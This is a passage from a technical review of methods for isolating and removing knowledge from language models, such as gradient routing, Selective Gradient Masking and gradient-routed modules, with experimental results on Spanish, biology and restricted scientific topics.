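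English and Chinese also shared few of their top 30 experts, because each language used many experts in rotation. A short list therefore leaves out many of the experts these languages use. Comparing experts layer by layer showed more overlap. The Jaccard index for Bengali and English averaged 0.12 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle layers and 0.05 in the late layers. For Russian and English, the averages were 0.41, 0.43 and 0.17.

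The team then selected and removed experts for Bengali, 128 in Qwen and 16 in Phi. The table shows scores before and after the removal on TyDiQA, a test in which models find answers in a passage.

| Language | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Phi, before | Phi, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 51.5 | 1.0 | 36.0 | 1.9 |
| Telugu | 58.6 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Korean | 48.4 | 12.5 | 19.8 | 16.6 |
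| Arabic | 49.5 | 26.8 | 36.8 | 12.0 |
| Russian | 27.0 | 17.9 | 16.2 | 7.9 |
| Swahili | 27.1 | 21.1 | 11.6 | 3.5 |
| Finnish | 23.0 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| English | 24.2 | 24.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| Indonesian | 26.9 | 31.0 | 22.1 | 18.8 |

Zheng and colleagues' table does not support their conclusion that they have isolated a subnetwork specific to Bengali. Removing the subnetwork from Qwen lowered the Telugu score slightly more than the Bengali score, and cut the Korean score by about three quarters. The removal scores only about 0.4 on Mueller and colleagues' selectivity ratio. A test on Bengali and English alone would have suggested almost perfect isolation.

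The five languages that lost the most in Qwen are the five not written in the Latin alphabet, so many of these experts may handle unfamiliar scripts rather than Bengali. Phi fits this pattern less well, since Swahili lost most of its score and Korean kept most of its score. The selection method also contributes to the damage, because in the middle layers it deliberately picks experts that all the languages use. It does this because the team's main aim was to improve Bengali by further training, not to remove it.

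That further training also gives little sign that the languages are separate. Training the 128 Bengali experts on Bengali text raised Qwen's Bengali score by 2.7 points, but training 128 random experts on the same text raised it by 2.0. Training experts chosen for Indonesian, on Indonesian text, raised the Bengali score by 2.5. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences may be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the pattern of sharing across layers did not hold in every model family.

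### Busy experts and specialised experts

Some routers assign text to experts largely by the identity of the token rather than by subject, as critics of the Goodfire neuron study found, which can make neurons look more specialised than they are. Developers usually add a loss term that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, but a router could satisfy it by sending tokens at random.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Routing in Gradient Space* on five mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks each. They measured an expert's *purity*, the share of its training signal that comes from the task contributing most to it. Load-balancing terms spread the load more evenly across experts but barely changed purity.

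Their alternative rewards the router for grouping examples whose gradients point in similar directions. For each expert, it adds up the gradients of the examples assigned to it, squares the length of the total, and divides by the number of examples. The score is the sum of these results over all experts. Suppose two experts split three examples with gradients of length 1. The first two gradients have a dot product of 0.9 with each other and 0.2 with the third. Putting the first two together scores 2.9, while either of the other pairings scores 2.2.

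When small trainable experts were added to frozen language models, this method produced the highest purity of the seven the team compared. Average accuracy was 1.1 points higher than with training on the tasks alone. Purity shows which tasks shape an expert, but not what the model would lose if that expert were removed. The method also relies on some labelling, because each gradient in these experiments came from a group of up to eight examples of the same task.

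## Gradient routing: training one concept into a removable region

The router in a mixture-of-experts model selects which neurons process a token, and only those neurons learn from it. In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), every text can run through the whole network, but a label on the text determines which parts learn from it. To place chess knowledge in a particular region, a developer labels some chess texts and lets them train only that region. Deleting the region after training should remove what the model learned about chess.

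### The update rule

Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask before the weights change. In the simplest version, the update for example i is

w ← w − η(mᵢ ∘ gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on that example, η is the step size, mᵢ is the mask, which contains one number for each weight, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. A mask value of 1 lets a weight learn normally, 0 freezes it for this example, and a negative value moves it in the direction that makes the prediction worse. The mask is not used to compute the prediction.

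Suppose a layer has a permanent region R and a removable region F. Each has one weight for chess and one for recipes, and all four weights start at 0. The prediction for a chess text is the sum of the two chess weights, and likewise for recipes. The target is always 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate η is 0.5.

The first example is a labeled chess text. The prediction is 0, so the gradient is −1 for both chess weights. The mask is 0 for R and 1 for F, so only F's chess weight rises. The next example is an ordinary recipe. The gradient is −1 for both recipe weights, but the mask is 1 everywhere, so both rise.

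| | R, chess | F, chess | R, recipes | F, recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the labelled chess text | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After the ordinary recipe | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting F now removes everything the layer learned about chess, but it also cuts the prediction for recipes from 1 to 0.5, because the mask only kept chess out of R and recipes could still train F. A practical method therefore also has to make R work without F.

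### Splitting a code for digits

One of the first experiments used an autoencoder that compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. Gradients from digits 0 to 4 could reach the encoder only through one half of the code, and gradients from digits 5 to 9 only through the other half. To test the split, Cloud and colleagues trained a separate decoder on each half, without letting these decoders influence the encoder.

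The decoder for the second half redrew digits 5 to 9 with an average pixel error of 0.08. On digits 0 to 4 its error was 0.32, and it drew almost the same image every time. The decoder for the first half showed the reverse pattern. Few other experiments have tested each of two regions in the same network on the other's data as well as its own.

Routing split the code only when the loss also included a penalty on the size of the numbers in the code. Digits have so much in common that an autoencoder trained only on 5 to 9, with no penalty, redrew 0 to 4 just as accurately. With a penalty but still no routing, its errors were 0.11 on the digits it had seen and 0.27 on the others, so the penalty accounts for much of the effect. Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say it requires heavy regularisation. An image classifier with 100 categories, split in half in a similar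 way, became significantly less accurate.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

For language models, the same team developed a procedure with three steps:

1. *Expand*: add new neurons to some of the MLP blocks.
2. *Route*: train the model from scratch. On tokens typical of the unwanted texts, let the new neurons learn normally, and slow or reverse learning in the original neurons of those blocks.
3. *Ablate*: delete the new neurons, then train very briefly on wanted text to repair the damage.

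One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 children's stories. The unwanted stories were the 20% that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. Each of the first five MLP blocks received 64 new neurons. The mask value depended on the token. The word "tree", which occurred only in unwanted stories, had a value of −0.75 for the original neurons, while "the" had a value of 1 and so trained all neurons normally. "Bird", which was more common in stories with trees, had a value in between.

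The team compared the result with three alternatives. Data filtering trains a new model without the labelled stories. When every unwanted story has a label, this model has seen none of them and serves as a reference. RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted text. DEMix gives the labelled stories their own expert in each layer, and the researchers then delete those experts. They also ran a relearning test with 64 of the unwanted stories.

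With complete labels, RMU produced the highest loss on stories about trees, but relearning reversed most of that increase. Filtering resisted relearning best. Expand, Route, Ablate resisted it about as well as RMU, after a correction for the method's general damage to the model. When some unwanted stories were unlabeled, it outperformed all three alternatives, including filtering, both before and after relearning. But it made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

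Sample stories show that Expand, Route, Ablate damaged more than the model's knowledge of trees. Given an opening line about a big oak tree, one filtered model wrote a fluent story in which the oak was called Bob and went shopping for thread. After Expand, Route, Ablate, the model wrote broken sentences, and some of the same faults appeared in its stories about a kind girl called Lily.

In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the team chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on specialised biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion was not selective. The team then repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text and ran a relearning test of 20 steps on two biology texts. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18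 above its original level on the specialised biology texts and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. This comparison is biased in the method's favour, because the repair used thousands of different passages and the relearning test used only two. When the team instead retrained the model on its original mixture of texts, the loss on the biology texts stayed about 0.1 above its original level, while the loss on ordinary text recovered almost completely.

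### Selective Gradient Masking

The successor to this procedure divides the existing network instead of adding neurons. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call it Selective Gradient Masking. In every layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons for the unwanted concept. The removable region consists of the weights that lead into and out of these parts. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

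| Text | Prediction uses | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Removable region only |
| No reliable label | Whole network | All |
| Reliably labelled as wanted | Network without the region | All except the region |

The last row solves the problem with recipes in the worked example. If F is off during training on the recipe, only R's recipe weight rises, so deleting F later doesn't harm performance on recipes.

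Selective Gradient Masking also applies its masks at a different point from the 2024 experiments, which masked the gradient at the activations of neurons or layers. This stopped the gradient from travelling further back by that route, which distorted the gradients reaching earlier layers. Unwanted text could also still change the output weights of neurons outside the region, because the gradient for such a weight is the neuron's activation times the gradient at the block's output, and the mask changes neither. Selective Gradient Masking calculates every gradient normally and sets those outside the region to zero just before the update. It does this in all layers, whereas the 2024 method left some unmasked.

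Shilov and colleagues used the older method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. At the end of training, the model's losses were about the same as those a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20% of its training.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

In the first test, the concept to remove was Spanish. The researchers had an AI model translate a collection of English children's stories into Spanish, then trained a model with 64 million parameters on both versions, 1.2 billion tokens in all. To simulate an imperfect classifier, they left a varying share of the Spanish stories unlabeled.

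Deleting a region can make the model assign extremely low probabilities to the relevant words, which raises the loss even though a trivial correction would lower it again. The team therefore fitted one adjustment per vocabulary token, using both Spanish and English text, before measuring most losses.

With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, the model's loss on Spanish was almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish. Its loss on English was slightly higher than that of a model trained on the filtered data, and about equal to that model's loss after 80% of its training. The method also removed more Spanish than filtering did at every higher share of missing labels the team tried. It was better than the 2024 method on both languages at every share.

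### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Spanish is easy to separate from English because many of its tokens never occur in English text. Biology is harder, since it shares vocabulary and facts with medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text.

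The team compared the method with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, the team calculated how much compute ordinary training on all of Wikipedia would need to reach each loss. A penalty of 5% means the model is only as good as one trained ordinarily with 5% less compute.

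| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they were trained for the same number of steps on only the remaining articles, so their training included more text on other subjects. The 5% figure appears as 6% in parts of the paper.

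The 38% penalty on related subjects is the most important figure for isolation. The weakly filtered model was trained on no articles labelled as biology, yet its penalty on these subjects was only 7%, so losing the content that those articles share with related subjects cannot explain the rest of the 38%. Shilov and colleagues attribute the larger penalty to biology inside articles on medicine and chemistry, which the filter missed and their method removed. But the figures would be the same if the region had also learned medicine that has little to do with biology. Separate tests of medical knowledge could distinguish the two explanations. The models were too small for meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the paper relies on losses throughout.

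The penalty on biology was already 85% before the region was deleted, and deletion raised it to 99%. The intact model had never learned much biology, because labelled biology articles could train only one attention head and 64 neurons per layer. This matters to a developer who wants to offer the intact model to trusted biologists, but not to one who only wants the version without biology.

For that purpose, the team tried a looser version that had 256 neurons per layer in the region and let training on biology articles change the token embeddings and the output weights of all MLP neurons. The penalty on biology was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. The intact model was more capable than in the stricter version, but the removal was less complete.

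### How fast biology comes back

In the relearning test, the researchers trained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on all of Wikipedia. Each training step used about 260,000 tokens of biology.

| Model | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 |

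RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge, consistent with Deeb and Roger's 2024 results on retraining unlearned models. The model with the deleted region took as long to relearn biology as one that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects.

A model that is weaker overall might also relearn more slowly, so the team repeated the test using earlier versions of the filtered models that were no better at general knowledge than the Selective Gradient Masking model. That model then took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Because its loss fell faster at first, the researchers infer that the deletion removed some of the biology only superficially. They also checked that the high loss on biology articles was spread across many tokens and did not come from a few extreme values.

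### Absorption

Filtering depends on good labels, because a filtered model learns from every unwanted text that the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues propose that gradient routing is less sensitive to missing labels because of *absorption*, the tendency of a region trained on labelled examples to also learn from unlabelled ones. They suggest that the labelled texts create useful features in the region, and that these features then help predict related unlabelled texts, which reduces the error on those texts and leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

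The worked example shows how this could happen. Training on three labelled chess texts raises F's chess weight to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, while R's stays at 0. If the next chess text is unlabelled, the prediction is already 0.875, so the remaining error of 0.125 raises each chess weight by only 0.0625. Had a filter removed the three labelled texts, the same unlabelled text would have raised R's chess weight by 0.5, eight times as much. The order of the texts matters too, since an unlabelled text at the start of training would also have raised R's chess weight by 0.5.

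This also explains why DEMix failed when labels were missing. Its expert for unwanted stories was switched off whenever a story had no label, so it could not reduce the error on those stories, and the other expert learned about trees from scratch. For absorption to work, the removable region has to contribute to predictions on unlabelled text.

Absorption can extend well beyond the labelled material. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. The other tokens most closely aligned with this entry included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", with "Japan", "London" and "almonds" further down the list. This is useful if the label stands for a broad concept such as western states, but a developer who wanted to remove California and keep Oregon could not directly control how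 far absorption extends.

### Measuring what leaks

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the permanent part of the network had learned about Spanish. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. They then deleted the removable region from a gradient-routed model, measured its loss on Spanish, and used the ordinary models to estimate how much Spanish training data would give the same loss. *Leakage* is this amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the routed model's training data.

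In one run, about 144 million tokens of Spanish, 20% of the total, were unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. With gradient routing, leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

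Leakage was consistently lower in larger models, across four sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters. The removable region had 64 neurons per layer in every model, so its share of the MLP neurons fell from an eighth to a thirty-second. This is encouraging for large models, but the larger models also trained on more text, including more labelled Spanish, and the experiment does not separate the effect of size from that of data. The leakage figures also use losses without the correction for extremely improbable words. If deleting the region inflated the loss on Spanish, leakage would look smaller than it was.

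The team also tested labelling errors in both directions, leaving some Spanish stories unlabelled and labelling some English stories as Spanish. When the simulated classifier missed some Spanish stories, Selective Gradient Masking usually removed more Spanish than filtering did. The advantage was greatest when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. The loss on English was usually higher than with filtering, but the gap narrowed as the classifier got worse. The simulated errors were random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, which may be less similar to the labelled text.

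### How strong is the evidence for absorption?

Low leakage shows that missing labels do little harm. To look for the reason, Shilov and colleagues took a trained bilingual model and measured the gradients that individual stories produced without masks. Because the removable region and the rest of the network differ in size, they divided the size of each gradient by the size of the weights. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the removable region than in the rest of the network, and English stories did the opposite.

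This fits the account of absorption, with one exception. In the permanent part of the network, Spanish and English stories produced gradients of similar size. If only size mattered, unlabelled Spanish stories would have changed the permanent weights considerably, but the leakage was tiny. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters. They measured these gradients in a model trained with perfect labels, so the result does not show how unlabelled stories spread through the network during training.

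In exploratory experiments for *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) did not find such a clear pattern. Gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the removable part and the part they kept, and they call their evidence for absorption weak. The evidence that routing tolerates missing labels is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it does.

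### Applying the method to a finished model

Both of the earlier studies trained models from scratch, which takes a lot of compute. Cloud and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with Expand, Route, Ablate to remove knowledge from a model that had already learned it, but could not get it to work. They suspected that once a model's representations of concepts have formed, it is too late to rearrange them.

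Ward and colleagues have since made gradient routing work after the initial training, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. They freeze the original weights, add two small sets of new neurons, and route examples of an unwanted behaviour to one set, which they later delete. This only partly resolves the earlier doubt, because the new neurons can capture a behaviour that the model picks up during fine-tuning, but knowledge already in the frozen weights stays there.

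### From one region to several

Shilov and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia experiment with articles on the military and warfare and found a similar trade-off between removal and damage. Because the two experiments used separate models, they don't show whether a biology region and a military region could coexist in one model, or whether deleting one would leave the other working.

Absorption may make it harder to keep several regions separate. If a model had one region for virology and another for medicine, an unlabelled article about vaccine trials could train both. Deleting the virology region might then remove some medical knowledge, even though the two regions shared no weights. These experiments could not detect this problem because they used only one removable region.

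In their 2024 work, Cloud and colleagues report splitting the digit code into ten parts, one for each digit, though they give no figures. But they suspect that simple attempts to give many concepts a region each would lead to a high training loss. They also describe the method as sensitive to the choice of texts, regions and mask values, all of which someone would have to choose for every additional concept.

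The model's size also limits how many concepts can have separate regions. The region in the Wikipedia model uses one attention head and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons per layer. Separate regions of that size for 32 concepts would use every attention head and half of the MLP neurons. A model with hundreds of removable concepts would need much smaller regions, extra parameters for each concept, or regions that share neurons.

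## Gradient-routed modules for up to twenty topics

Roland and colleagues make room for more removable concepts by adding parameters for each one, using gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Every restricted topic gets a small module of extra neurons in each MLP block, and a developer can switch off any combination of modules after training. GRAM puts up to twenty modules in the same model, whereas earlier work on gradient routing removed one region from each language model.

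### One expert per domain

GRAM builds on *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), which replaced every MLP block with eight separate blocks, called experts, one for each domain of text. The domains include court opinions, medical papers and product reviews. A document's source determines which expert processes it and is trained on it, so the model needs no learned router. All domains share the attention layers and token embeddings.

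To test removal, they disabled one expert at a time in their smallest model and measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on that expert's domain. Perplexity averaged 18.2 with all experts available and 28.5 without the matching expert. Models retrained without the domain averaged 30.6, so disabling an expert produced 83% of the increase caused by leaving the domain out of training. Gururangan and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee complete forgetting, because the shared attention layers learned from every domain.

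Since the experts share no MLP neurons, each has to learn grammar and general facts on its own. This works if every domain has plenty of text, as Gururangan and colleagues assumed. In early trials, they found that adding shared MLP layers made the model worse at the most distinctive domains. But the topics a developer wants to restrict are often a tiny share of the training text, and an expert trained only on that share has too little text to learn the language.

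### A permanent core with small modules

GRAM therefore keeps a large core MLP that is always on. The output of each MLP block is

h′ = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Here h is the input, E₁ is the core MLP, and E₂ to E_N are the modules, one per restricted topic. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The attention layers and embeddings count as part of the core, so a developer cannot remove what they learn. Training follows two rules:

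| Text in the batch | Prediction uses | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Core text | Core, plus one random module with probability p_cr | All weights in use |
| Text on topic i | Core and module i | Module i always, core with probability p_as |

p_cr stands for *core robustness* and p_as for *auxiliary spread*. A third setting, the *auxiliary factor* p_af, controls how often training samples each topic. As in the method of Shilov and colleagues, each set of weights has its own optimiser. A shared optimiser could keep updating a module on batches that gave it no gradient, because momentum carries over from earlier steps.

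Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the simplest description of the method, in which the core is frozen whenever the model trains on a restricted topic. But in the main experiments, the core learned from 30% or 50% of the batches on restricted topics.

### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report results as *compute ratios*. They first train a baseline, an ordinary model that learns from all the text, and record its loss on each topic about 100 times along the way. They fit a curve to these points,

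L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. Solving for s gives the step at which the baseline reached any given loss ℓ:

s = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

Another model's compute ratio is the step at which the baseline reaches that model's loss, divided by the step at which the baseline reaches its own final loss. Suppose A is 8, α is 0.1, s₀ is 0 and the baseline trained for 20,000 steps, ending at a loss of 2.97. The baseline reaches a loss of 3.2 at step (8/3.2)¹⁰, or about 9,537, so a model with that loss has a compute ratio of 0.48. The model's loss is only 8% higher than the baseline's final loss, but the baseline reached it less than halfway through training.

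A ratio of 0.48 after a removal should be compared with the scores of models that never saw the topic, which are also well above zero. Much of what it takes to predict a virology paper is grammar and general science, which a model can learn from other text, so the ratio doesn't mean that 48% of the knowledge is left.

Raising p_as made the model better at the topics but weakened their isolation, so removing them was much less effective. In a test on children's stories with p_as at 0, topics scored 0.88 with their module on and 0.69 with it off. With p_as at 1, where the core learned from everything, those scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89.

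Core robustness is meant to keep the core working whether or not a module is on. With p_cr at 0, the modules never ran on ordinary text during training, and switching one on lowered the core score from 0.98 to 0.87. With p_cr at 1, a module was always on during training, and the core came to depend on it, scoring only 0.79 alone. For values between 0.4 and 0.8, the core scored about 0.93 with or without a module.

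### Four topics in children's stories

The first main experiment used two million synthetic stories with 48 labelled topics. Roland and colleagues restricted the first four in alphabetical order, which were deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They trained a GRAM model with 26 million parameters and compared it with five models trained on filtered data, one on the core stories alone and four on the core stories plus one restricted topic each.

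Topics with their module on averaged 0.95, compared with 0.96 for filtered models that had seen the topic. Removed topics averaged 0.77, compared with 0.78 for filtered models that had not. One prompt described a boy called Samuel who wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

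DEMix scored 0.18 on retained topics and 0.25 on core stories. Roland and colleagues blame the lack of a shared core. This explains the 0.18 better than the 0.25, since the expert for core stories was trained on 44 of the 48 topics.

Roland and colleagues also give the score for every topic with each module on, which few studies of several regions do:

| Module on | Core | Deadlines | Aliens | Bygone eras | Cultures |
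|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.940 | 0.612 | 0.691 | 0.903 | 0.851 |
| Deadlines | 0.935 | 0.966 | 0.689 | 0.902 | 0.856 |
| Aliens | 0.934 | 0.612 | 0.988 | 0.897 | 0.849 |
| Bygone eras | 0.939 | 0.617 | 0.691 | 0.926 | 0.865 |
| Cultures | 0.938 | 0.620 | 0.691 | 0.913 | 0.929 |

The deadline module changes the score for its own topic by 0.354 and the other four scores by 0.013 in total, a selectivity ratio of about 27 by the measure of Mueller and colleagues. The module for bygone eras changes its own topic's score by only 0.023 and the others by 0.020, a ratio of just over 1. Most of the small changes are within the margins of error, so the exact ratios mean little, but the two modules clearly differ in selectivity.

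The weak result for bygone eras is mostly due to the topic rather than the module. A filtered model that had seen no stories on that topic scored 0.90, and one that had seen them scored 0.96. A model can evidently learn most of what it needs to predict stories about the past from stories about other topics, so no method could remove much by withholding the topic's own stories.

### From four topics to twenty

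Roland and colleagues then raised the number of restricted topics in steps from 4 to 20. These topics always made up 20% of the training text in total, so each topic's average share fell from 5% to 1%. The core score stayed around 0.88, and retained topics scored between 0.89 and 0.91. Removed topics scored between 0.65 and 0.74 before brief retraining on them, and between 0.71 and 0.84 afterwards. Scores on removed topics tended to rise both before and after retraining as the researchers added topics, so forgetting became modestly weaker.

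They attribute this to each module having less text to learn its topic from. The choice of topics may also have contributed. The larger sets add topics to the smaller ones in alphabetical order, and core stories may largely cover some of the added topics, as they do bygone eras. Filtered models for the 20 topics would show how much forgetting was possible, but the paper reports none for this experiment.

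The model also grew, because each module added 192 neurons per layer. Twenty modules had 3,840 neurons per layer, about twice the core's 1,856. The computation per token stayed the same because training never used more than one module at a time. The experiment therefore shows that many modules can coexist when each has its own neurons, but not that 20 topics can fit in the number of neurons used for four.

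### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Children's stories are easy to sort by topic, so Roland and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of core text and 40 million tokens for each of four restricted topics. The core text was educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. The restricted topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a specialised or private codebase. The core included general papers so that the modules could not score well just by learning the format of a scientific paper.

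Each module had a tenth as many neurons as the core MLP. The team compared GRAM with three alternatives:

- Filtering trained five separate models, which took five times as much compute.
- LoRA started from a model trained only on core text, froze it, and trained a separate low-rank adapter for each topic. The adapters had as many parameters as the GRAM modules.
- MaxEnt, an unlearning method, took the finished baseline and trained it to be as uncertain as possible on the topics to remove.

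The relearning test used about 1.3% of each removed topic's training text. The table shows average compute ratios.

| Method | Core | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt appeared to remove the most, but relearning reversed most of that removal. This agrees with Shone and Dunlap's finding that most unlearning methods they tested seem to hide knowledge. GRAM came close to filtering on removal and was slightly easier to retrain. LoRA did a little better than GRAM on both measures, perhaps because its core never learned from the restricted text.

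GRAM and LoRA beat filtering on retained topics. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from learning all four topics together, since a filtered model is trained on at most one. But GRAM's training also sampled Lisp at four times its normal rate and the other topics at three times theirs, which probably helped.

Scores for removed topics average 0.54 but vary widely. With only the virology module on, the model scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. If those scores are similar in the other configurations, the average implies about 0.69 for virology when its module is off. Lisp has its own syntax and rarely appears elsewhere, so removing its module removes nearly all of the model's ability on Lisp. Without the cybersecurity module, the model still predicts cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did after three quarters of its training.

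Much of that remaining ability may come from the core text. Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source, so they would have counted an article about viruses as core if it appeared in the 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages. Their filtered models learned from the same pages. GRAM matches filtering in this experiment, but both methods remove only what a set of specialised papers added, which may be much less than everything a model knows about virology.

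In a sentence about latent herpes infection, switching off the virology module raised the loss mainly on specialised words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly changed it on function words. This was one of a few sentences the team chose as illustrations. The team also turned each module down gradually by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. The topic's score fell steadily, while the core score stayed about the same.

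### Using several modules together

Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 configurations, and filtering would need a separate model for each. But no more than one module was ever on at a time during training. The modules might interfere when several add their outputs to the same residual stream, so Roland and colleagues tested all four together, and did the same with the four LoRA adapters.

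| Text | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all on | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

GRAM's average score for retained topics was 0.97 with one module on at a time and 0.93 with all four on, while LoRA's fell from 0.98 to 0.81. Adding the other three LoRA adapters, including the one for cybersecurity, raised the cybersecurity score by only 0.07. GRAM's modules combined much better, although the core score dropped by 0.06. The team reports results with no module, one module and all four, which covers 6 of the 16 configurations. The ten configurations with two or three modules are untested, but their scores probably fall in between.

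Adapters interfere with each other because each one is trained separately to correct the frozen model. An adapter adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix W. With two adapters, the output for an input x is Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x. When x comes from the first adapter's topic, the last term is usually not zero, and the first adapter was trained without that term.

Double counting could make this worse. Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics all consist largely of scientific papers, so their adapters may all learn the same adjustment towards academic prose. If the frozen model falls short by 1 and each of the three adapters has learned to add 1, the sum overshoots by 2. In GRAM, the core also learns from half of the restricted batches and could make the shared adjustment itself. This explanation is a conjecture, and Roland and colleagues say they cannot clearly explain why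 GRAM combines better. The shape of the modules is probably not the reason. In models with 100 million parameters, GRAM with LoRA-shaped modules performed much like ordinary GRAM, though that comparison did not include combinations.

*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) found similar interference between adapters from different developers. Adding four public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 60.3% on mathematical word problems and from 62.8% to 44.5% on programming. Halving every adapter raised mathematics to 70.5% and programming to 56.1%. None of the four adapters improved the mathematics score when used alone, so halving them restored what the original model could do rather than combining new skills. Defective adapters can also exaggerate interference. Including one made for an earlier Llama version roughly doubled the measured damage to mathematics.

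In *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine adapters by training the connections between them. A new adapter can use the inputs that older adapters respond to, but it cannot change their outputs. On four language-understanding tasks with Llama-3.2-3B, this method's average score was 0.783, compared with 0.605 for the strongest competing method. Each added adapter requires another pass over training data from the old and new tasks. The older adapters keep computing the same thing, but the new one adds its output on every input, so the model's answers to old tasks can change.

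Keeping adapters orthogonal may not be enough either. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) studies combinations such as an object from one adapter and a visual style from another. It reports that strictly orthogonal updates removed direct interference but did not by themselves separate the meanings.

The test of GRAM also measured each topic separately, with no questions that require combining what two modules have learned. *Position* (2025) explains why adding adapters may fail on such questions. Suppose one adapter has learned which laboratory studies a certain virus, and another has learned which software that laboratory uses. If the combined model is asked which software is used to study the virus, it may blend the two adapters' answers instead of using one to find the other. GRAM's modules are non-linear and share a trained core, so they may do better, but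 this would need to be tested.

### When half of the labels are missing

The experiments so far assume that every restricted text has a label. Roland and colleagues also trained models with 400 million parameters after removing half of all labels. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as core text. GRAM used all modules on that text and updated all weights.

With every module off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted topics, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Roland and colleagues think this is because the modules absorbed unlabelled text. GRAM's core score was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

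GRAM's advantage shrank after relearning. GRAM rose to 0.76, while filtering stayed at 0.85 and LoRA reached 0.86, so part of what GRAM removed was easy to restore. As in the tests on Spanish, labels were missing at random, whereas a real classifier's errors are not random. The team tested the model only with all modules off, so it is unclear how well the modules would work for users permitted to use them.

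### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To test whether isolation holds in larger models, Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes. They increased the amount of training text with model size and kept the restricted topics at 1% of the core text. They compared configurations that kept virology and removed the other three topics. The table shows the average compute ratio on the removed topics.

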